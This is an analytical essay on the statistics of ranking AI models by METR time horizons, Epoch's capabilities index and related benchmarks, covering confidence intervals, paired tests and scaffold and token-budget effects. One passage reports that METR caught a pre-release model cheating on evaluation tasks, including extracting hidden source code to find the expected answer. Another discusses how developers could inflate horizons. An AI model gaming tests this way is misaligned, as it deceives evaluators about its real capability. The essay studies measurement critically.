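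METR's intervals are wide enough that Gemini 3 Pro could really rank above or below GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes intervals of a factor of two in both directions as common. That would mean roughly two to eight hours for Gemini 3 Pro and roughly three to 13 for GPT-5.2. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that Opus 4.5 really beats Gemini 3 Pro on tasks like METR's, and about an 85% chance that GPT-5.2 does. Both figures favour a real reversal but are well short of the usual 95% standard. The same note describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if it lowered GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left Gemini 3 Pro unchanged, Gemini 3 Pro would remain last.

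Epoch's index intervals overlap as well, and its scores have since changed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists GPT-5.2 at 155 points, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Opus 4.5 at 152, so Epoch and METR both rank GPT-5.2 first. The rankings now differ only in the order of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which are one point apart on Epoch's index. One point corresponds to a difference of about 17% in time horizon, far less than either organization can detect.

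### How an R² of 0.92 allows the wrong order

R² compares a line's errors with the spread of the data, which is wide here. Epoch lists METR horizons for 31 models released since 2023, ranging from 36 seconds for a version of GPT-3.5 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of about 480. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of these horizons is about 1.4, so a typical model's horizon differs from the geometric mean by a factor of about four.

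An R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance unexplained. With a standard deviation of 1.4 on the natural log scale, the typical error is √0.08 × 1.4 ≈ 0.4, or a factor of about 1.5. That is much smaller than a factor of 480, and it barely affects the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The predictions put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 by a factor of 1.4, and GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.35. Both gaps are smaller than the typical error for a single model, and a comparison involves two such errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each of these pairs has nearly a 30% chance of being reversed, and all three models land in the predicted order a little less than half the time. So the wrong order in February was unsurprising for a regression that was as accurate as reported. The wide range of dates raises the regression's R², just as it raises correlations between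 series.

Chance probably doesn't fully explain the prediction errors, because they vary by company. The 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.4), OpenAI's o3 (146.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2) had almost the same score in Epoch's December index. A line through Epoch's three December predictions gives each a horizon of about 90 minutes, but METR had measured 122 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 91 for o3 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

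The paper's formula shows the same pattern for Claude. With the capability scores that Ho and colleagues published, it predicts a horizon of 43 minutes for Claude Opus 4, half the 86 minutes that METR measured. METR's figure was also at least double the formula's for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.5 times as high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, the formula's predictions were 18% to 32% too high. METR ran those four models at medium effort while the index used high effort, which may account for some of the excess.

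Ho and colleagues noticed something similar in individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short, while the companies' positions were reversed on GeoBench, a test of locating images. A later Epoch analysis, linked in abstatisticalconsulting's blog post *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, found that Claude models systematically overperform at software engineering and underperform at mathematics. METR's tasks reward software engineering and test little mathematics. Readers could have guessed from earlier Claude and Gemini models that the index would rate Opus 4.5 too low for METR's purposes and Gemini 3 Pro too high.

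Running more tasks would reduce the random part of the error but not this part. A software-only index might be a better predictor, although the negative R² for SWE-bench Verified is a reason not to assume so.

### Predictions from Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which first appeared in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the institute, it covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

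Anthropic published its internal ECI values only as a chart. abstatisticalconsulting, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, read the values off the chart and regressed the logarithm of METR's horizons on them. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon and predicts 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. At 80% success, the predictions are 2.6 and 5.5 hours.

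A high R² was easier to reach here than in Epoch's regression (above 0.99 against 0.92) because this regression covers only Claude models. That removes the differences between companies that made the December predictions less accurate. Successive models from one company also tend to improve on both scales at once. A fit like this may predict the next Claude model's result well, but it cannot show how that model ranks against its rivals.

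The first version of Anthropic's chart also had a scaling mistake. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points. Anthropic instead gave 130 points to the October 2024 model of the same name, which scores 134 on Epoch's December 2025 scale. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7. The mistake made its scores misleading when compared with Epoch's, but it should not have affected the predicted horizons, because the regression's slope and intercept adjust to any shifting or stretching of the index.

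A change in the benchmarks, by contrast, can move models relative to each other. Anthropic based its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches, and every point on the chart moved slightly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up by the consultant abstatisticalconsulting, repeated the regression. Mythos Preview's predicted horizon fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8, and its predicted 80% horizon fell from 5.5 hours to 4.6. Opus 4.7's predicted horizon fell from 18.8 hours to 15.4, and Opus 4.8's was 20 hours.

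METR could check these forecasts only for the 80% horizon, since its 1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview and found an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, compared with the 5.5 hours predicted. The consultant attributes the discrepancy to METR having tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's scores are for the one it launched on 7 April. This is plausible, because UK AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests. For software work, the explanation remains untested unless METR measures the launch version. Over a third of the discrepancy disappeared when Anthropic changed its set of evaluations, without any new measurement from METR.

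Readers of the two indices also disagreed about how big a jump Mythos was. The writer Todd reported that, on Anthropic's version, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A comment on his post pointed out that another chart, which put Mythos on trend, used the same Anthropic data converted to Epoch's public scale. Few results link the two scales, so the estimated size of the jump depends heavily on the conversion.

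### The dispute over real work

By November 2026 people were using the index to estimate METR-style horizons for models that METR had not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. For the same models at 80% success, the index-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the index-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes and nine minutes.

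Naam concludes that the charts badly misrepresent what AI can do now. He argues that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, and that this favors tidy problems over the messy ones in real work.

One reply is that the two sets of numbers describe different tasks. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than economically valuable labour. They are self-contained and well specified, and their lengths are based on how long they take newcomers. If a job takes a newcomer four hours and an engineer who knows the code one hour, it counts as a four-hour task on METR's scale and perhaps a one-hour task on a company's. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33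 is about one and a half orders of magnitude, which is within that range.

I think this reply supports much of Naam's argument. If a METR horizon of several hours can go with an internal horizon of minutes, then forecasts that treat the METR figure as hours of ordinary work are wrong, whether or not METR encouraged that reading. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the estimates themselves.

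Some of the gap may come from errors in METR's 80% horizons, before any extrapolation. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that these horizons overstate current capability by roughly a factor of ten. METR's curve doesn't account for some two-hour tasks being much harder than others, and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. If that is right, Naam's 33 and 41 shrink to about three and four, which differences in context and tidiness could easily explain.

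The 26.7-hour figure also depends on extrapolating the regression a long way. In the Mythos predictions, the 50% horizon was about seven times the 80% horizon. At that ratio, 26.7 hours at 80% implies a 50% horizon of nearly 200 hours. METR warns that its 1.1 measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

None of this bears much on the order of the models, because an overstatement that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The difference between 33 and 41 could in principle be evidence of OpenAI's and Google's relative positions, but each company measured its horizon on its own staff's work.

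## Confidence intervals, small task sets and which orders they support

A *shared error* multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order, but a model-specific error can reverse it. METR's published confidence intervals reflect both kinds of error, so they are a poor guide to whether one model actually has a longer horizon than another.

The choice of whom to time mostly causes errors that all models share. If METR timed top engineers instead of the professionals it pays, they would finish the same tasks sooner, and every model's horizon would be shorter. The averaging method matters too. According to a list of limitations of METR's method that one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR, the ordinary average of people's times would be about 25% longer than the geometric mean METR uses. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic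 timing error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one model's horizon rose by 28% and a rival's by 47%, the ratio between them would change by only about 15%.

Cheating distorts some models' results more than others'. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. The counting rule hardly matters for a model that seldom cheats, so the choice of rule could by itself decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

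### Overlapping intervals and paired comparisons

Many readers treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. On the 1.1 suite, METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval 117 to 480) and 121 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3 (74 to 201). The intervals overlap from 117 to 201 minutes, and o3's best estimate lies inside GPT-5's interval, so by this rule the data don't show which model is better.

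That rule is too strict. For o3 to be level with GPT-5, GPT-5's true horizon would have to be well below its estimate, or o3's well above, or some of both. Intervals just touch when both errors are at the edge of what is plausible, in opposite directions, and that is much less likely than either error alone. What matters is the uncertainty of the gap itself:

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

Here s is the standard error of the gap, s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two models' scores, and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0. If r is 1 and the standard errors are equal, the errors cancel and s is 0.

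Horizons grow multiplicatively, so the calculation uses natural logarithms. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 is ln(214/121) = 0.57. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is ln(480/117)/3.92 = 0.36 for GPT-5 and ln(201/74)/3.92 = 0.25 for o3.

- With independent errors, s is 0.44, so the gap is 1.29 standard errors and GPT-5 is ahead with probability of about 0.90.
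- With r = 0.5, s falls to 0.32, the gap is 1.78 standard errors and the probability is about 0.96.

The usual 95% standard requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which this pair would reach if r were about 0.6. These probabilities also assume that both models were equally likely to be ahead before the test. GPT-5 came out later and from the same company, so a reader who takes that into account would give it a higher probability of being ahead.

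The errors should correlate because both models took the same tasks. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy, both horizons come out too high. But METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how large the correlation, r, is. In each resample, a paired bootstrap would draw the same task families for both models, fit both curves and record the ratio of the two horizons. Outsiders can run one because METR publishes its raw data. According to the limitations list, error bars on comparisons between models should be "a bit smaller" than those on single models, but there is still little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. For the rivals of December 2025, r = 0.5 would raise the chance that GPT-5.2's true horizon is longer than Gemini 3 Pro's from about 85% to about 92%.

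Pairing is easiest to see with plain passes and fails. Suppose two models each attempt the same 200 tasks once, and model A passes 120 while model B passes 104. Treated as two separate samples, the gap of eight percentage points is only 1.6 standard errors. Now suppose that both models passed 97 of the tasks and both failed 73, so that A alone passed 23 and B alone passed seven. The tasks with the same result for both carry no information about which model is better. On the other 30, A won 23 to seven, and the test is

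z = (a − b) / √(a + b) = (23 − 7) / √30 = 2.9

where *a* and *b* count the tasks that only A or only B passed. The totals are the same as before, but the evidence is now strong. Had the models split 40 to 24, again with 120 and 104 passes, *z* would be 2.0.

When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems and used a paired test to compare each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, although o3's two horizon intervals, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150, largely overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a larger factor than o3's, from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, but METR did not report that difference as significant. METR notes that its intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also allow for a different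 draw of tasks.

Some comparisons remain inconclusive even with pairing. Between April and September 2025, companies released o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On METR's older suite, their horizons ranged from 75 minutes for Sonnet 4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5. Even with r = 0.5, none of the 21 pairs among these seven models reaches the 95% standard. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 come closest, at a probability of 0.96. GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February and has a horizon of 56 minutes, does reach the standard.

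### The shortage of long tasks

A suite separates two models only through tasks that one passes and the other fails, and for the best models those are now the long tasks. METR's 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228, up from 14 out of 170. These additions helped lower the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 long tasks have a measured human completion time, compared with six of the 14 in the older suite.

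By a rough calculation, a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass only about five more of the 31 long tasks than a model with a 16-hour horizon. This assumes that the tasks all take about 15 hours and that both models have the steepness of 1 used in the earlier examples. METR's formula then predicts 16 passes for the weaker model and 21 for the stronger. The shorter tasks do little to separate the models, since both should pass most of them. If the stronger model passed eight long tasks that the weaker one failed, and failed three that the weaker one passed, *z* would be 1.5, below the usual threshold for statistical significance even in a paired test.

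This first became a serious problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is almost exactly the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and only four reliably.

The long upper side of Opus 4.6's interval hardly affects whether it beats Opus 4.5, because that side concerns how far ahead Opus 4.6 might be. The lower side of Opus 4.6's interval and the upper side of Opus 4.5's give a probability that Opus 4.6 is ahead of about 0.91 if the errors are independent and 0.97 if they are correlated at r = 0.5. METR published the Opus 4.5 figure before its March correction, which lowered recent horizons, so the true probabilities are probably a little higher.

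That lead depends on a few tasks, though. About 15% of the suite is public: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. When METR recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone, most changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to seven hours 11 minutes.

Four machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench explain almost all of the fall. Opus 4.5 passed them 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three every time and the other 86% of the time. In these tasks, the model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR concludes that the result mainly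 shows how much a small number of tasks can move a horizon.

A real strength in optimisation should count in a model's favour, but how much it counts depends on how many such tasks METR happened to include. Without the public tasks, the probability that Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 drops to between 0.7 and 0.9, if the older model's estimate changed as little as most did. Seven hours is still inside the published interval, but most readers remember the single figure of 12 hours, which doesn't show that a shift of this size was possible.

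The best-known complaint about small task counts predates Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. (The suite's 14 tasks of eight hours or more are a separate group.) With 14 tasks, one more pass raises the success rate by seven percentage points. The essay's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four. The six failures pulled down the curve, so its horizon came out at 59 minutes even though it passed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests, without direct evidence, that Anthropic had avoided training its models for those.

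The essay also argues that companies could raise their models' horizons, perhaps unintentionally, by training on the subjects the tasks cover. The HCAST paper describes each task's topic, and many tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers train on anyway. This would be a model-specific error, since it favours whichever company trains most on those subjects. METR's private-only check partly addresses this. If companies had trained on the published tasks themselves, most models should have had shorter horizons without them, and at 50% they did not. But the check can't detect training on similar tasks, which is the essay's main concern.

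METR staff replied in the discussion and afterwards. One, speaking personally, refitted the data with a different curve and still found an exponential trend, which bears more on the rate of progress than on the ranking. A co-author of the original paper agreed that the number and range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the measure. METR's later list of limitations explains that the team had put the quality of tasks before their quantity, that around 170 tasks had been enough at first, and that the lack of tasks over two hours was becoming a problem. Its author said they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR released the larger suite soon after.

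The number 14 overstates the problem somewhat, because METR's curve uses results from every task, not just those near the horizon. A commenter on the essay estimated horizons from only the nearby tasks and got slightly wider intervals and a similar trend. The extra precision is real only if the curve has the right shape, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results suggest that it sometimes doesn't. According to another comment, Opus 4.5 passed 75% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about double GPT-5's and triple o3's. The five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 amounts to eight or nine tasks in a 170-task suite.

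METR warns about measurements above 16 hours, so two models that both exceed that length on the 1.1 suite have no established order. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should help.

A task can't help rank models if they all fail it or all succeed at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. This is evidence of what current models lack, but it doesn't help rank them.

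### Noise in the human times

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR modelled the errors as bell curves on the log scale, with standard deviations of 0.78 for a single timing and 1.05 for a guess, which gives its error factors of about three and four. Averaging four people's times halves the standard deviation of a single timing, but guesses do not improve in this way, and 26 of the 31 longest tasks rely on them. On METR's figures, a task with a guessed length of 16 hours has about a one in four chance of taking less than eight.

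The true chance is probably higher. Tasks get onto a list of the longest partly because someone overestimated them, so the errors at the top of the list don't average out to zero. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks. METR tried two ways of measuring the effect:

- Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.
- METR also added extra noise to the times, watched how the horizons changed and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to seven hours 38 minutes. With the private tasks alone, it came to five hours 20 minutes.

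METR warns against relying on these numbers. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5.

Noise in the human times therefore exaggerates the lead of the best models more than it changes their order, since every model is scored against the same wrong lengths. It can still reverse the order of two close models with different strengths, if one passes a task whose listed length is too long and the other passes one whose listed length is too short. Counting which tasks each model passed, as in the paired test above, avoids the problem because it does not use human times, but it gives only an order and no horizon.

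### The margin on 322 questions

The Virology Capabilities Test has no human times to worry about and more items than METR's suite, but its margin is still wide. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 322 questions and a score of 45%, this gives a margin of ±5.4 percentage points, or about 17 questions. The score is clearly above the virologists' 22.1%. A reader who has only the percentages of two models scoring near this level needs a gap of about 7.7 points, or 25 questions, to say that one beats the other. That gap is √2 times the margin because both scores have error.

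A paired comparison can separate two models with a smaller gap. If *D* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, the gap has to exceed roughly 1.96 × √(D/n). Two unrelated models that each score 45% would differ on about half of the questions, which gives the same 7.7 points. Models that learned from much the same literature will probably differ on fewer, and if they differ on 20%, a gap of 4.9 points is enough.

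Refusals weaken both kinds of comparison. A fair pairing can use only the questions both models answered, so if one model refuses 60% of 322 questions, 129 remain. The margin of error on one score then grows to ±8.6 points.

All of these margins are calculated as if the questions were drawn independently from a larger pool. If several questions test the same laboratory technique, they are related in the same way as tasks within one of METR's families, and the real margins are wider.

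### Leaders that the index cannot separate

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model on its capabilities index, so the standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.29. The table uses scores that Epoch AI took from the index on 1 September 2026 and compares seven strong models with Claude Fable 5, which was then first. The last two columns give the probability that Fable 5 is really ahead, calculated as for GPT-5 and o3.

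| Model | Index score | 90% interval | Fable 5 ahead, independent errors | Fable 5 ahead, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
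| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The top four models on the index, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are within 1.4 points of each other. If all four were exactly equal, luck alone would typically spread their scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the correlation, so their order is no better than a guess. Fable 5 is very probably ahead of Opus 4.8, although their intervals overlap by half a point and they would count as tied under the overlap rule.

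For these leaders, r is probably well above zero. The intervals widen with distance from GPT-5, one of the two anchors of the scale: 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, 3.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.0 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Fable 5. Some of the extra width must come from uncertainty about how far to stretch the top of the scale, which raises or lowers all the leaders' scores together. Epoch already draws 500 bootstrap samples of the index, and could settle the question with a paired comparison that counts the share of samples in which one model outscores another.

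Other errors affect only one model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, about two and a half times as wide as that of any other model released in the same month. A model with few benchmark results would have an interval like this. Qwen3-Max could rank almost anywhere among models released around the same time.

Newer models have since passed Fable 5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If their intervals are about as wide as Fable 5's, the probability that GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 is only 0.77 to 0.85. Its four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol reaches the 95% standard if the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, but not if they are independent.

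At this width, the index can order two leading models only if their scores are at least 3.7 to 5.3 points apart. The best scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of that size represents three to five months of progress. METR's intervals for GPT-5 and o3 imply a similar limit. Two models' time horizons must differ by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.4, which is four to five months of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Hong names Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the current top two on the index. The index does not show which of them is better unless one leads by about four points or more.

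## Rank changes within one series: reliability level, repeat runs and computing budget

A single organization that runs the same tasks on the same models can still publish more than one ranking. METR does so whenever its 50% and 80% time horizons rank models differently. In December 2025 it announced a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest it had published. The announcement, reposted on LessWrong as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, put the model's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. That was shorter than the 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from the month before.

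The OpenAI model was well behind at the 50% level. In its November report on the model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, which it later listed as 173 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. METR attributes the reversal to Opus 4.5 doing relatively well on long tasks, which gives it a flatter success curve.

### When the 50% and 80% orders differ

On METR's curve, a model's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), where β is the curve's steepness. For Opus 4.5 the divisor is 289/27 = 10.7, which makes β about 0.58. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it is 173/32 = 5.4, and β is about 0.82. If model A has the longer 50% horizon, it falls behind model B at 80% when

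h_A / h_B < 4^(1/β_A − 1/β_B)

Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of 1.67 at 50% reliability, but its divisor was 1.98 times as large, so it was about 16% behind at 80%. The two fitted curves cross at tasks of about 49 minutes, where both models have a predicted success rate of 74%. Opus 4.5 therefore ranks higher at any reliability level below 74% and lower at any level above it.

The choice matters more as the required reliability rises. In METR's January list of limitations (METR, 2026), the author notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The same formula gives 98% horizons of about 22 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 91 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a fourfold lead at 98% although it trails at 50%. Neither figure is reliable, though. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse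 tasks at each length, and METR's whole suite is smaller than that.

With one slope for all models, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, so the order cannot reverse. That version predicted best in METR's March tests, and the versions with separate slopes predicted better the more strongly METR pulled those slopes towards their average. For Claude Opus 4.6, sharing the slope shortens the 50% horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight and lengthens the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 95. Opus 4.5 also has a flat curve, so a shared slope would probably shorten its 50% horizon and lengthen its 80% horizon too. Opus 4.5 would then lead GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at both levels or trail it at both.

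There is good reason to suspect that the 80% order partly reflects how the curve is fitted. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. According to the limitations list, a model can lower its own 80% horizon by improving on tasks it usually fails. Its extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model does not fail more of them. The author calls the 80% horizon something of an afterthought.

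Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect, because METR's fit penalizes each result by −ln(p), where p is the probability the curve gave that result. If a curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on a ten-second task and the model fails, the penalty is 6.9, as much as for ten results on tasks where the curve predicts a coin toss. A shallower curve reduces that penalty. A commenter on the December announcement suspected this had happened with Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had previously had the largest ratio between its two horizons and had failed some tasks lasting two seconds and two minutes. The same commenter read METR's charts as showing that Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of those between four and 16 hours, a pattern that no curve falling steadily with task length can fit.

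Grok 4 also ranked differently at the two reliability levels. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post from the day METR scored GPT-5, Grok 4 had held the record at 50% with one hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the record at 80% with 20 minutes. GPT-5 then took first place at both levels.

The evidence favors Opus 4.5 over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 50% reliability, and the two models are nearly tied at 80%, so neither order is firmly established. Given METR's published intervals at 50% reliability on the older suite, the probability that Opus 4.5 is really ahead is about 0.78 if the errors are independent and 0.86 if they are correlated at r = 0.5. At 80%, the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from nine to 80 minutes. If the interval for Opus 4.5 is about as wide in proportion, the probability that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is ahead is only about 0.6. Comparing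 how often each model passed tasks of, say, 15 minutes to an hour would be more informative about reliability on short work than either fitted curve.

### Repeat runs under old and new software

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect gives a rare view of what happens when one evaluator measures the same thing twice. METR's January announcement lists the horizons of the five models it ran on the old tasks under both systems:

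| Model | Old system (Vivaria) | New system (Inspect) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |

All five models kept their places, but this is limited evidence that the ranking is stable, because the longest horizon is more than 30 times the shortest. A model's horizon typically changes by a factor of about 1.3 between the two columns, so the ratio between two models' horizons would typically shift by a factor of about 1.4. With shifts of that size, o3 and Sonnet 4.5, which were 1.3 times apart under the old system, would swap in nearly a quarter of reruns, and the whole order of five would stay the same about 70% of the time. These figures are rough because they are estimated from only five models.

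A rerun matters more where models have similar time horizons. On the old tasks and system, METR measured time horizons of 138 minutes for GPT-5, 122 for Sonnet 4.5, 114 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 109 for Grok 4. Sonnet 4.5's result under the new system is higher than GPT-5's old figure, but METR did not publish a result for GPT-5 on the old tasks under the new system, so GPT-5's figure could have risen too.

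Some of the change comes from the software and some from chance. METR thinks that GPT-4o and o3, the two models with a significant difference in its paired tests, were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Both are OpenAI models, and the three models without a significant difference are from Anthropic. If that pattern is real, changing the software can favor one company's models over another's.

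However, METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the enlarged suite under both systems, and the difference almost disappeared. o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 minutes under Inspect. The significant result on the old tasks may have depended on a few of those tasks.

Sonnet 4.5's horizon could change by 34% without a significant difference because the paired test compares average success rates over all the tasks. A few extra passes on long tasks can greatly lengthen a strong model's horizon while barely changing that average. METR also tested each task separately. The models did better under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three.

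The scaffold can matter much more than this when it does not suit the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' own agent products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with METR's default scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant.

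For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, however, METR estimated a horizon of under an hour in Codex and two hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold, although it could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. An hour would have placed the model behind o3 and Claude Opus 4 instead of ahead of GPT-5. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex around somewhat different workflows from those METR's tasks need. Because METR picks a scaffold for each model, its ranking compares models in setups that suit them. Someone who uses each model only in its maker's product could see a different order.

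### Token budgets

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop a run, usually by limiting the number of *tokens*, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far more than the usual budget, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

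A cap lowers everyone's score, but it changes the order only if models gain at different rates. If success is a straight line in the logarithm of the budget, two models swap places after

number of doublings = (s_A − s_B) / (g_B − g_A)

where *s* is a model's success rate at the starting budget and *g* is what it gains with each doubling. Suppose that at two million tokens model A passes 50% of tasks and gains two points per doubling, while model B passes 45% and gains five. They draw level after 1.67 doublings, at about 6.3 million tokens. By 50 million, B leads by 68% to 59%. If both gained five points, A would stay ahead at every budget.

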